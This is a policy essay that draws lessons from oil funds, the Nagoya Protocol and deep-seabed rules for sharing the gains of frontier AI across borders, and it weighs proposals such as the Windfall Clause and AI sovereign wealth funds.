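# Lessons from Resource and Genetic-Resource Regimes for Sharing the Gains of Advanced AI

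## What benefit-sharing regimes are and why AI raises the same question

Benefit-sharing is a rule or promise that those who gain from a resource or technology will pass part of the gain to other people. In a well-known domestic example, Norway's government puts the state's income from offshore oil and gas into a savings fund and spends a small part of the fund each year through the national budget, so a Norwegian nurse with no part in the oil industry still gets some of the gain. A nurse in Ethiopia who pays for a chatbot built in California gets the use of it. Any profit belongs to the company's shareholders, and the tax on that profit goes mostly to governments abroad. Ethiopia may add a sales tax to her bill, but neither she nor her government has a claim on what the company earns.

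Many people have proposed sharing the gains of AI more widely. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), written for the Centre for the Governance of AI, cites calls from a United Nations advisory body, Trump administration officials who want American technology to spread abroad, and AI companies themselves. The first principle in OpenAI's 2018 charter is "broadly distributed benefits". States have tried for much longer to share the gains from oil, seabed minerals and genetic material, and their successes and failures are the nearest thing to evidence on how such a promise might work for AI.

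### The basic terms

Benefit-sharing was an idea in international law before it was applied to natural resources. Morgera (2024), in *Fair and Equitable Benefit-Sharing in International Law*, traces it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which gives everyone a right to share in the benefits of scientific advancement. Treaty drafters have since used the term to mean a treaty's general aim, an obligation on states, a right, and a safeguard for communities near a mine or a nature reserve. Morgera found no case in which states had understood the concept without ambiguity or made it work satisfactorily. She also argues that "sharing", unlike a one-way transfer, implies that recipients have a say in what counts as a benefit and how to divide it.

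Dennis and colleagues define AI benefit-sharing more loosely, as any effort that helps people in other countries obtain the economic or social gains from AI, or obtain them sooner. A government loan that helps an American company sell its models in Africa could qualify, though the company gives up nothing. The resource regimes mostly use the narrower definition, in which whoever gains hands over part of the gain.

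Three terms from economics describe what can be shared. Economic rent is income above what it takes to keep a resource or business in use. If a barrel of oil sells for $70 and $30 covers every cost of producing it, including the return that investors require, the other $40 is rent. A government can tax part of that $40 without stopping production. A royalty is a payment for each unit or a share of sales, owed whether or not the producer makes a profit. A 10% royalty on a $70 barrel is $7 whether the barrel costs $30 or $68 to produce, so a producer with costs of $68 loses money. A windfall is income far above what anyone expected or what was needed to attract the investment. If a war raises the price from $70 to $120, the extra $50 is a windfall to a company that had planned on $70.

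The choice among them matters because an AI company with large sales and no profit would owe a good deal under a royalty but nothing under a tax on rent.

### Four families of arrangement

**National oil and mineral funds.** In most countries the state owns the oil and minerals underground, which gives it a right to payment when companies extract them. Companies pay the treasury royalties and taxes, or give the state a share of the output. Some governments then move part of the money into a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund often built from resource income. Norway's fund holds savings for the whole nation, while Alaska, which owns much of its oil-bearing land, pays its residents a yearly dividend from its fund. In both places the state shares something it already owned with its own people, and foreigners have no claim to it.

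The **Nagoya Protocol**, a 2010 agreement under the Convention on Biological Diversity, covers genetic resources, meaning plants, microbes and other living material whose genes researchers can use, for example to breed a crop or find a drug. Under its rule of access and benefit-sharing (ABS), a company or laboratory that wants the material needs the consent of the country it comes from and must agree a contract for sharing any benefits of the research. This right rests on each state's sovereignty over the resources in its territory. Benefits go to the country, and also to Indigenous peoples and local communities where they hold the material or the knowledge of its uses. Morgera points out that leaving the terms to private contracts disadvantages the side with less bargaining power. A separate treaty on crop plants instead uses a standard contract for listed crops such as rice, potato and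 maize. It directs benefits to farmers, especially in developing countries, whether or not they supplied any seed. Neither agreement was designed for digital sequence information (DSI), genetic data that researchers can download without a physical sample, and states have since set up the Cali Fund to invite payments from companies that use it.

Under the 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, the deep seabed beyond national jurisdiction is the common heritage of mankind. No state may own it, and its use must benefit all. Mining companies are to pay the International Seabed Authority, an intergovernmental body, which is to share the proceeds equitably among states. Because the right belongs to humankind as a whole, a landlocked country has the same standing as a mining power. The convention also obliges coastal states to share, through the Authority, part of the revenue from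 minerals on the outer continental shelf, the part of the seabed they control that lies farthest from land. Morgera noted in 2023 that states had yet to settle precise rules for dividing either stream of money.

**Remedies for the resource curse** deal with how governments manage resource income once they have it. The resource curse is the disputed finding that countries rich in natural resources do worse in growth, government or peace than similar countries without them. Governments have responded with laws that limit how much oil income they may spend in a year, independently managed funds, published accounts of what companies pay, and direct cash payments to citizens. In each case a government binds itself under its own law, with the intention of benefiting its citizens, and no outsider pays anything. The remedies matter for AI because a poor state that received a large outside income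 from AI might face the same problems as an oil state.

### How concentrated frontier AI is

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day, and the business of building and selling them. Frontier AI companies are mainly in two host states, the United States and China. Dennis and colleagues wrote in early 2025 that firms in France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates were also pursuing similar capabilities. Almost every other country is a state without an AI industry, meaning here that it has no frontier developer of its own and its people buy or use AI made abroad.

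AI computing power is concentrated in a few countries and companies. *Geopolitics of AI*, a data collection from the research institute Epoch AI, estimates from customs records that 72% of the AI computing power installed since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, including the chips China makes for itself. That leaves less than a fifth for all other countries. According to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Chip production is also concentrated. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* reports that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip.

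AI revenue has grown very fast and gone to very few firms. AI companies usually report a run rate, meaning recent revenue scaled up to a full year. Anthropic's was about $81 billion at the end of October 2026, according to its filing with the American securities regulator (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*, 2026). OpenAI's was about $50 billion at the end of November (EconoTimes, *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November*, 2026). Together they come to roughly $131 billion, up from $30 billion at the start of the year (You and Bye, *An update on AI’s most important number*, 2026). Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as these two American companies.

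Such figures call for caution because press reports can be far off. *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) corrected earlier reports that had put OpenAI at about $70 billion. Revenue also differs from rent because AI companies have large costs. Anthropic's filing lists $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all of it for computing capacity. Spread evenly over the world's population, $131 billion would come to about $16 a person a year, before subtracting the cost of chips. The windfall that AI benefit-sharing plans would distribute may come later.

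### Whether markets would spread the gains unaided

A technology can benefit people widely even when few countries produce it. Few countries build airliners, for example, yet people nearly everywhere fly in them. Dennis and colleagues list this possibility first among the challenges to benefit-sharing, because it may make benefit-sharing redundant. Software spreads more easily than machinery. By early 2025, people in more than 150 countries had downloaded Meta's Llama models hundreds of millions of times, and the price of using leading models through their developers' online services was falling quickly. Most people will never need to build a model to gain from one. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) likewise concludes that most developing countries can benefit substantially without advancing the frontier, though all of them need to adapt AI to local conditions. It also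 found that firms in developing countries have caught up with American firms in their rate of AI adoption, although the gaps are wider for more complex uses.

Falling prices could make AI more affordable for the nurse in Ethiopia. Dennis and colleagues calculated that moderate monthly use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model of the time, cost $18 for a million tokens (the word fragments developers use to meter text) of input and a million of output. That was about 9% of monthly income per head in India and 17% in Ethiopia. A tenfold fall in price would bring the Ethiopian figure below 2%, and a fall of that size is quite plausible for a model of fixed ability. However, the price of the newest model need not fall along with the price of last year's.

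Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone with the hardware can download and run, put some limit on what the leading firms can charge. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* lists a finding that in October 2026 the best open-weight models scored as well on cybersecurity skills, the only area compared, as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. The World Bank found that the share of notable new models that are open has declined steadily since 2020, so this limit on prices depends on a few companies continuing to release their weights.

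Figures on generative AI use can support either the claim that markets are working or the claim that they are failing. Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) estimated that 27.5% of working-age people in the Global North and 15.4% in the Global South used generative AI in the first quarter of the year, and described the gap as widening. For the second quarter, 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), a Chinese news report on Microsoft's next release, gives 28.8% and 16.2%. The gap grew from 12.1 to 12.6 percentage points, but use grew slightly faster proportionally in the South, and the North's rate stayed at about 1.8 times the South's.

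Access to AI depends on infrastructure as well as price. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* estimated that nearly four billion people lack the basics needed to use AI, namely electricity, an internet connection and computing. Cheaper models don't help someone without electricity. The World Bank's *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026) says AI could bring a century's development in a decade, but only if governments close the gaps in power, connectivity, skills and institutions. The poorest countries are badly placed to do that because they have heavy debts and weak investment, as Axios' *Poorest countries aren't set up to benefit from AI productivity* (2026) reported from another World Bank study.

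A joint paper by the International Labour Organization and the World Bank warns that generative AI could disrupt jobs in developing economies faster than it raises productivity, according to Digital Watch's *ILO and World Bank paper says GenAI may deepen labour-market divides*. So far, however, the World Bank has found that ChatGPT displaced far more work in high-income countries than in poorer ones.

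Separating two kinds of gain makes the argument about redundancy easier to judge, though this distinction is an inference and not a finding of these studies. Trade gives users the difference between what a tool is worth to them and what they pay for it, but it does not give them the seller's profits, or their government the tax on those profits. Where competition pushes prices down, users everywhere gain and rent shrinks, leaving little to share. If a few firms can keep prices high, rent accumulates in the host states, and the claim that markets will spread the gains is weakest when the rent is largest. Both could happen together, with cheap models for everyday tasks and very profitable ones for research or engineering.

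Even if markets fall short, a sharing regime may not do better. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, argue that earlier benefit-sharing efforts had mixed results and rarely evened out differences in power. They write that countries that gave access to their genetic resources have usually not received the pandemic products and other benefits that came from the research. They also worry that "sharing" can resemble dependency, with poorer countries waiting on decisions made in Washington or Beijing. Their short opinion essay relies more on examples than data, but it is a fair warning against copying an older regime because its stated purpose sounds right.

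### How to compare AI with oil, genes and the seabed

AI differs from oil in too many ways for a whole regime to carry over, but the parts of a regime can be compared one at a time. For each design feature, such as a royalty, a consent rule, a common fund or a limit on spending, the question is what the feature depended on in its original setting and whether AI shares that condition.

An oil royalty depends on a government that owns the oil, can count the barrels, and knows that the field cannot move to another country. Ethiopia owns no part of the AI models its citizens use, so the first condition fails. It may be able to see some of what its residents pay to foreign AI companies, so the second holds in part. The third is unclear, because a company can move its data centers but not its Ethiopian customers. Where a condition fails, some other source of leverage might take its place.

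The comparison can also show that a regime was not to blame for its poor results. If a fund collected little because the industry it was meant to draw on never grew, its low revenue is poor evidence about a levy on an industry that already sells more than $130 billion a year.

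## Proposals for sharing the gains of frontier AI across borders

Proposals for sharing the gains of frontier AI abroad differ in what would be shared. Dennis and colleagues identify three routes. Companies or host states can share the resources for developing AI, chiefly computing power, trained people, data and knowledge of training methods. They can share access to finished systems by lowering prices, subsidising users or releasing model weights. Or they can share financial proceeds, such as part of a company's profits or part of the tax a government collects on them.

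Each route reaches different people first. Subsidised computing power in Nairobi helps Kenyan developers, and other Kenyans gain later if those developers build something useful. A cash payment can go directly to a poor family, which may have better uses for the money than AI. Dennis and colleagues see this flexibility as the advantage of cash, though they note that large-scale redistribution from a single industry would be unusual. When they wrote in early 2025, no programme of any of these kinds was large or inclusive enough to count as a global scheme.

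### Why anyone would share

Dennis and colleagues identify three motives for benefit-sharing. One is to speed up growth in poorer countries, partly because automation could erode their advantage in labour-intensive work. Another is technological self-determination, meaning that a country can develop, adopt and regulate technology to suit its own needs. A government that runs its hospitals and tax office on foreign AI has little protection if the supplier changes the terms.

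Host states also have geopolitical reasons to share. They can use AI benefits to win allies, or offer them to countries that accept common safety rules. Dennis and colleagues compare the second approach to the American "Atoms for Peace" agenda, which promoted peaceful uses of nuclear technology while trying to contain its dangers. A credible promise to share might also slow a race, because a country that expects part of the gains has less reason to rush out a risky system of its own.

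Only the geopolitical motive gives a host state a selfish reason to pay, so it may well determine which schemes get built and on what terms. The Export-Import Bank of the United States, which finances foreign purchases of American goods, authorised nearly $8 million between January 2020 and September 2023 to help other countries buy American AI technology. That is a small sum, and even a much larger one would do little for a Kenyan developer who hopes to compete with American products.

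### Five objections

Dennis and colleagues also list five challenges that could defeat any of the routes. One is that markets might spread the gains anyway, making sharing redundant. Another is that sharing might be intractable, because governments or companies would have to give up something valuable and international promises are hard to enforce. Foreign aid is a discouraging precedent. The UN has long asked rich countries to give 0.7% of their national income, and in 2023 only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded that target.

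Sharing technology could increase the danger from AI. Wider access might help someone plan a cyberattack or build a biological weapon, and a company cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it. More developers at the frontier could also increase the pressure to skimp on safety tests. Promising money to a lagging state may persuade it to stay out of a race between countries, but giving it technology may bring it close enough to the leader to make racing worthwhile.

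Geopolitics can also hinder benefit-sharing. The United States already restricts exports of advanced chips, and Dennis and colleagues expect sharing to be most contentious when AI matters most for national strategy. Their last concern is coercion. Donors favor cloud computing partly because they can adjust or withdraw access as needed, but this also lets them threaten to cut it off. A host state could even restrict a technology that would otherwise spread through trade, then offer to relax the restriction in return for concessions.

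These objections apply unequally to sharing money and sharing technology, although that comparison is an inference. A cash payment doesn't give anyone a dangerous model, so it avoids much of the safety problem, even if the recipient could spend it on chips. But payers are harder to persuade, because cash is a plain loss to them while cheap access can win customers. Cash doesn't protect recipients against coercion either, since a donor can stop a yearly payment as easily as it can close a cloud account.

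### The Windfall Clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposes that AI companies commit in advance, by private contract, to give away part of any historically unprecedented profits. Its indicative threshold for a windfall is an annual profit, before income tax, of 1% of gross world product, the total output of the world economy, so the threshold rises as the economy grows. The company would sign the contract with a "distributor", an organisation that receives the money and uses it for the common good.

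The payments work like an income tax with brackets. In the illustrative version, a company owes nothing on profit up to 0.1% of world output, 1% on the slice between 0.1% and 1%, 20% on the slice between 1% and 10%, and 50% on anything above that. Because each rate applies only to its own slice, a company always keeps more by earning more.

The 1% rate is deliberately low, roughly the share of profit that a typical Fortune 500 company already gives to charity. Small payments before any windfall would let the distributor set up its procedures while little is at stake. They would also make it harder for a company to argue later that it never intended to be bound by the contract.

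Calculating what a company would owe requires a figure for world output. The table uses an assumed $120 trillion, a round number for 2026 at market exchange rates.

| Slice of yearly profit | Share of world output | Rate | Owed on $200 billion | Owed on $2 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First $120 billion | 0–0.1% | 0% | $0 | $0 |
| $120 billion to $1.2 trillion | 0.1–1% | 1% | $0.8 billion | $10.8 billion |
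| $1.2 trillion to $12 trillion | 1–10% | 20% | $0 | $160 billion |
| Above $12 trillion | over 10% | 50% | $0 | $0 |
| **Total** | | | **$0.8 billion** | **$170.8 billion** |

A company with $200 billion of profit would therefore owe 0.4% of it, or about ten cents for each person in the world, while one with $2 trillion would owe 8.5%, or about $21 a person. The larger bill depends heavily on assumed world output. It would be $209 billion if world output were $100 trillion and $132.6 billion if it were $140 trillion. The smaller bill would stay between $600 million and $1 billion over that range.

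Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI would owe anything today. Both companies' annual revenue run rates are below $120 billion, so each would fall in the 0% bracket even if all its revenue were profit. When O'Keefe and colleagues wrote, Saudi Aramco was the only company in the world with profits large enough for the 1% bracket. Apple's profits were about 0.06% of world output. They found no company in history that would have reached the 20% bracket.

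The brackets apply to each company separately, so the amount owed depends on how concentrated profits are, an effect that O'Keefe and colleagues' worked examples do not show. If ten companies each made $200 billion in profit instead of one making $2 trillion, together they would owe $8 billion, less than a twentieth of what the single company would owe. The clause would therefore collect very little from an AI boom spread over a dozen firms. It also binds only the companies that sign, so if most of the rent went to chipmakers, a contract with model developers would miss it.

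A shorter version, also called *The Windfall Clause* (2019), aims to have the commitment in force before any AI firm has a serious prospect of such profits. At that stage the promise will probably never fall due, so it costs shareholders little. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that American corporate law therefore permits it, even though directors must act in the company's interest. In return, the company might recruit more easily, earn public goodwill and face less risk that a foreign government will seize its assets. In the model in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), pledges also reduce the prize that companies race for, because the winner has already promised to give part of it away.

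This reasoning was stronger in 2020 than it is now. The combined revenue run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic more than quadrupled during 2026, and a promise costs more to make as its due date approaches. It is also far from certain that such promises would hold. OpenAI's original cap on investors' returns resembled the clause, and by early 2025 the company was reportedly planning to drop the cap.

O'Keefe and colleagues are much less specific about who would receive the money. They want the distributor to be effective, legitimate, safe from improper influence and acceptable to the AI companies, and they offer preliminary sketches of how it might work. Because the distributor is the other party to the contract, a government in Africa would presumably have no right of its own to sue for payment unless the contract gave it one.

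### A common fund, shares and a world tax

The simplest method that Dennis and colleagues describe is for host states to tax AI profits and increase their foreign aid, which requires no new institution. The record on the 0.7% aid target suggests that many voters in those states would object.

Dennis and colleagues also describe a multilateral fund that leading AI developers and host states would finance together. It would make grants to other countries for development goals or for the infrastructure people need to use AI. A joint fund would spare each donor from designing its own programme, and might look more legitimate than separate programmes. The fund would still depend on donors keeping their commitments.

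Public bodies could instead own part of the industry. Under a multilateral "AI growth bond", which Dennis and colleagues adapt from a 2024 proposal, a group of governments would buy shares in companies along the AI supply chain and distribute the dividends internationally. The shares would act as a kind of insurance against job losses, because if AI destroyed many jobs, those companies would presumably be doing well and there would be more dividends to distribute.

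But someone has to pay for the shares. At a payout of 5% a year, a fund would need $200 billion of shares to distribute $10 billion, a little over a dollar for each person in the world. If the fund bought them at the market price, it would earn only an ordinary return, and the payments would in effect be a gift from the governments that put up the $200 billion. AI companies and their existing shareholders would give something up only if the fund got its shares for less than they were worth.

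*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025), published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative in December 2025, sets out a broader plan. It combines redistribution of economic gains with technology transfer, training, and measures to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading. Two of its authors, Wiaterek and Snoeij, had earlier warned that sharing can resemble dependency. The framework makes safety part of the sharing agreement, whereas a cautious host state might treat safety as a reason to refuse one. This approach may disadvantage recipients, as the nuclear precedent shows. Dennis and colleagues point out that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty improved security but also created a lasting inequality between nuclear and non-nuclear powers, which has become more contentious over time.

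The largest proposal comes from the World Inequality Lab. *Global Justice Report* (Chancel, Dietrich and colleagues, 2026) calls for a Global Justice Fund with its own taxes on wealth and income. These would be added to national taxes and fall on roughly the richest 1% of the world's population. *How to Get There*, the Global Justice Project's chapter on the fund, puts its average spending from 2026 to 2060 at about 10% of world output a year, compared with less than 0.4% for development aid and the budgets of the international organisations combined.

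In the first decade, most of the tax revenue would go into a World Sovereign Fund, whose assets would reach about 60% of world output by 2035. Investment income would then gradually replace the taxes. Each country would receive a dividend in proportion to its population. The dividend would peak at about €1,900 a person around 2030 to 2040, and over the century it would average 8.8% of output in sub-Saharan Africa and 2.2% in North America and Oceania. Governments would have to spend it on climate investment, education and health.

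The fund would tax large fortunes whatever their origin, so it would reach the gains from AI through the wealth of the people who own AI companies. By inference, this has practical advantages. Nobody would have to define an AI company, and the tax would apply as soon as share prices rose, perhaps years before the companies made a profit. Getting states to agree would be difficult. Chancel and colleagues allow for a coalition without the United States or China, but a tax that left out both would miss many of the people who own frontier AI.

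Some of the same economists have since called for international ownership of AI companies. In the Paris Manifesto's *Against the international oligarchy*, published on November 21, 2026, more than a hundred researchers, including Daron Acemoglu, Esther Duflo and Thomas Piketty, proposed a new model of ownership for AI companies, "international and deprivatized". The manifesto covers the idea in one clause and does not specify who would hold the shares or how the owners would divide the income. The Paris Summit Against International Oligarchy, held the same day, included a session on who should own technology built from shared knowledge.

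### The American wealth-fund proposals

American politicians took up public ownership of AI companies in 2026, with Americans as the beneficiaries. On June 18 Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, introduced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act. As Leddy explains in *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*, the bill would impose a one-time tax on companies with more than $200 million in gross receipts from AI. Each company would pay by handing over 50% of its equity. Companies with other businesses would first have to separate them from their AI business.

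The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, estimated that the proposed fund would be worth $7 trillion at current valuations. A 5% annual dividend would come to $350 billion, enough to pay everyone in America more than $1,000. A seven-member commission, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would vote the fund's shares and could use those votes to block company decisions it thought harmful to Americans. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reports that the fund would also pay for education, health care and housing.

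None of this money would go abroad, judging by Sanders's announcement and press accounts of the bill. But Sanders argued in the Senate that people everywhere contributed the knowledge behind AI, so "the wealth it generates must benefit humanity". If the fund divided the same $350 billion among everyone in the world, each person would receive about $43 a year. Foreign investors, such as pension funds, would bear part of the cost because their stakes in affected companies would shrink along with those of other shareholders.

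Sanders cites the oil funds of Norway and Alaska as models in his article *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*. Tad DeHaven, an analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute whom Leddy quotes, objects that those funds hold revenue from resources the governments already owned or controlled. Under Sanders's proposal, the United States government would take shares in companies that private investors built. About seven in ten Americans in a June 2026 survey supported making AI companies transfer half their stock to a public fund, according to Fortune's *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers* (2026).

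The White House has also discussed a public stake, but in less detail. In June, President Trump told reporters that the government could make the public "a partnership in this revolution" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*). At that point, no legal mechanism existed for giving Americans equity in AI companies, according to Stan (2026, *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*). Vice President Vance said that Trump preferred "pre-distribution" to handing out cash (Tom's Hardware, 2026, *Bernie Sanders files bill proposing 50% public ownership of US AI firms*). The term usually means giving people assets early instead of redistributing income later.

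OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the US government a 5% stake (Abdullahi, 2026). At the $850 billion valuation that Stan reported, the stake would be worth $42.5 billion, or roughly $125 per American. Sanders's plan would produce about eight times that much per person every year.

Trump ordered officials to plan a national wealth fund in 2025, and the government has since taken holdings in Intel, US Steel and other companies. But DeHaven points out that an executive order cannot create a formal fund. There may also be less to share than AI companies' valuations suggest. Zuckerman, in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, noted in August 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic seemed to have struggled to turn a profit. He suspects that a public stake would mainly protect the companies from regulation and competition.

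DeHaven likewise warns that a government cannot neutrally regulate a company it partly owns. This conflict of interest could also affect other countries, though this is an inference. If Washington earned dividends from AI companies' sales in Ethiopia, it would have one more reason to oppose an Ethiopian tax on those sales. Public ownership in the country where AI companies are based could therefore make it harder for other countries to claim a share of the gains.

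Countries without an AI industry could also buy their own shares in AI companies. Norway's fund already invests in thousands of companies worldwide and is worth more than $390,000 per Norwegian citizen. Fortune reports that Canada, the United Kingdom, South Korea and Saudi Arabia are among the countries starting funds focused on AI. Leddy notes that Anthropic has called for "national sovereign wealth funds", and OpenAI for a "Public Wealth Fund" with a stake in AI. But a country needs savings to buy shares, and Ethiopia has nothing comparable to Norway's oil money.

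### The United Nations track

Most countries have had little part in international agreements on AI. Dennis and colleagues cite a UN report that examined seven recent initiatives outside the UN, such as the OECD's AI principles and the declarations from the AI safety summits. Only the members of the G7, a group of rich democracies, had joined all seven, and 118 countries had joined none.

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is meant to include everyone. Governments agreed to create it in the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 UN agreement on digital technology. The General Assembly established it in August 2025 and scheduled sessions for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Dennis and colleagues had suggested that it could host talks on benefit-sharing, where recipients would explain what they want and host states and companies would say what guarantees they can offer. They also cautioned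 that UN processes often move too slowly for AI, and that the Dialogue would need the leading AI companies to take part. The Dialogue can host discussions, but it cannot tax a company or make a state pay.

Funding for AI skills, data and computing power in developing countries depends on voluntary contributions. A 2023 commitment by the United Kingdom, Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and African partners totalled £80 million, and a later American partnership pledged $100 million. In February 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for a global fund with a target of $3 billion. That would be a one-time sum of about 37 cents per person worldwide, and less than 1% of what Sanders's fund would pay Americans in a year.

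## On what basis a country without an AI industry could claim a share

Most plans for sharing AI's gains depend on the goodwill of whoever holds the money. A company can decline to sign a windfall contract, and a host state can cut its aid budget. A country with oil, by contrast, has a right to payment. If a company pumps oil there without a licence, the government can stop the work, sue the company or seize the cargo.

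A state without an AI industry could bargain better if it had a right of that kind, or a moral argument strong enough to persuade host states to create one. Such a claim could rest on five grounds: territorial title, common ownership, need, contribution and compensation for harm. A country can have a strong case on one ground and none on another.

### Territorial title

The argument from territory is that a state is sovereign over the natural resources within its borders, so anyone who wants them needs its permission and must accept its price. Chile proposed in April 1952 that the right of peoples to self-determination should include "permanent sovereignty over their natural wealth and resources", according to the United Nations' *Permanent Sovereignty over Natural Resources*. The General Assembly adopted a full declaration, *United Nations General Assembly Resolution 1803* (1962), by 87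 votes to 2 with 12 abstentions. Its opening clause ties the right to national development and the people's well-being, and its principles cover nationalisation, foreign investment and the sharing of profits. The resolution does not bind states as a treaty does, but an oil state can usually enforce its title under its own law, because the oil cannot leave without passing through its territory.

The rule that users of genetic resources need a country's consent rests on the same argument. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Article 15. Access to Genetic Resources* leaves the percentage of benefits that users must share to "mutually agreed terms", so a country can enforce mainly its right to refuse access, plus any contract it negotiates.

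A country without an AI industry has no frontier AI within its borders. Territorial sovereignty therefore mostly strengthens the states that host AI companies, since those states can tax and restrict what the companies build.

Ethiopia is sovereign over other things that AI companies may want, such as minerals, sites for data centers, and customers. It is also sovereign over data on its own servers, but it can no longer withhold Ethiopian text once a copy is on a server in Virginia. Customers may be the better source of leverage. Wiaterek and Snoeij suggest that India, OpenAI's second-largest market, could demand benefits on its own terms. That power comes from the size of India's market, not from any title to AI, so Ethiopia has much less of it.

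### Common ownership

The argument from common ownership holds that if nobody made a resource and no state has title to it, it belongs to everyone, and whoever takes it owes something to everyone else. Of the three resources, only the deep seabed has this status. For genes, states chose national control, and the biodiversity treaty's preamble, reproduced on the treaty portal InforMEA, makes only conservation "a common concern of humankind". On the seabed, some proposals in the 1970s would have left most mining revenue for redistribution, but the Seabed Authority's consultants now expect only a small proportion to be available, according to Ranganathan's *Ownership in the Deep Seas* (2024).

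A country without an AI industry could base its claim on what went into frontier AI models, but not on the models themselves, because people made them. Thomas Paine argued in 1797 that the uncultivated earth is the common property of all, and some modern philosophers defend a worldwide trust that would charge for the use of natural resources. Such a trust could charge AI companies for copper and land, but it would charge every other user too and give no special claim on AI profits.

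Knowledge is the other shared input to AI. Williams (2026), in *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons*, compares AI training with the enclosure movement, in which wealthy English landowners turned common land into private property between about 1600 and 1800. Enclosure deprived villagers of grazing land, whereas a scientific paper remains available after a company trains a model on it. Williams acknowledges this difference and argues that AI also damages the scientific commons by flooding it with low-quality submissions.

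If knowledge belongs to everyone, AI companies may use it too, so common ownership supports a claim to payment only if use of the knowledge comes with conditions. Free-software developers attached such a condition through the GNU General Public License, which lets anyone modify a program but requires any modified version they release to carry the same licence. Developers can enforce this because they hold the copyright, but nobody holds a comparable right over Newton's laws or statistical methods.

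### Need and human rights

The argument from need is that everyone has a right to basic goods such as food, health care and schooling, that some people cannot get them without help, and that those who can help have a duty to do so. This duty does not depend on who owns the resource. A country could also appeal to the right to share in the benefits of science, which comes from Article 27 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. A 1966 covenant, which the United States has never ratified, made a similar right binding on the states that join it.

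None of the resource regimes gives a poor country an enforceable right to payment simply because it is poor. Need has affected how funds distribute money, as under the treaty on crop plants, but companies pay into that treaty's fund because they use seeds.

*The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, by the philosophers Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026), is the most thorough recent argument that need and justice create a claim on AI. Gabriel works at Google DeepMind, an AI developer. The two argue that everyone has a moral claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, meaning inventions that transform many parts of life and could create enormous value. They give five arguments for this claim and admit that each has limits. In their view, an opportunity to benefit is not enough, so a free chatbot does not benefit an Ethiopian who has no electricity.

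| Argument | Reasoning | Limits that Gabriel and Kasirzadeh admit |
|---|---|---|
| Human rights | Technology is often the best feasible way to provide basic goods | The claim ends once people's basic needs are met, and AI is not yet necessary for most of them |
| Global benefit | Anyone who can do great good at little cost ought to do it | AI is expensive to build, and philosophers disagree about how to count that cost |
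| Circumstances of birth | Life chances depend heavily on the luck of where a person is born, which is unfair | Many people accept that this is unfair but deny that it creates a duty |
| Tree of knowledge | Inventors build on other people's knowledge and work, so they owe something back | It is doubtful that literally everyone contributes |
| Global economic institutions | Rich and poor countries live under the same unjust economic rules | Theorists disagree about how much justice requires across borders |

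The argument from birth has the widest reach of those based on the recipient's situation. A child born in sub-Saharan Africa is fifteen times as likely to die before age five as one born in a high-income country. The claim has no upper limit, so it would continue after everyone had enough to eat. But it seems to apply to any wealth, since profits from shipping could pay for clinics in Ethiopia as well as profits from AI could.

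Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that technology shapes what people can do later in life, and that the large cash transfers fairness might require are not happening, so the duty passes to whoever can act. This argument supports sharing AI tools better than it supports a cash levy on AI companies alone.

Their central claim is "mechanism agnostic", so free services, open models, cheap market access or a share of profits could all satisfy it. They do not design an institution or say how much anyone should receive. An Ethiopian minister could therefore use their argument to criticise an arrangement that left Ethiopians with nothing, but not to calculate a payment or sue for one.

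### Contribution and the claim from training data

The contribution argument seems best suited to AI because it treats AI as something people made. AI companies built their models from text, images and biological data that people around the world produced. Someone who contributes to a valuable product without payment deserves a return, and a government may collect it for its people. The philosopher Robert Nozick objected that people owe nothing merely because they benefit from what others have done. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer that AI companies do not benefit passively, since they gather public knowledge on an industrial scale and sell what they make from it.

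Kandpal and Raffel (2025), in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, estimated what it would cost to pay people to write the training text for 64 language models. They assumed that people write 30 words a minute, with almost no time for thought, and earn $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. Even at that rate, about $2.14 per thousand words, the text for GPT-4 would have cost 300 times as much as the training run, and several recent datasets would have cost more than $10 billion.

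The assumptions are deliberately low. They put the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at $85,560, though its fifteenth edition cost $32 million to produce. But the cost of rewriting a text does not measure how much it added to a model, or how much a company owes its author. Most people who posted advice on a forum did so for reasons unrelated to AI. Developers can also use openly licensed collections, some with trillions of words, which limits what any one group of writers could demand.

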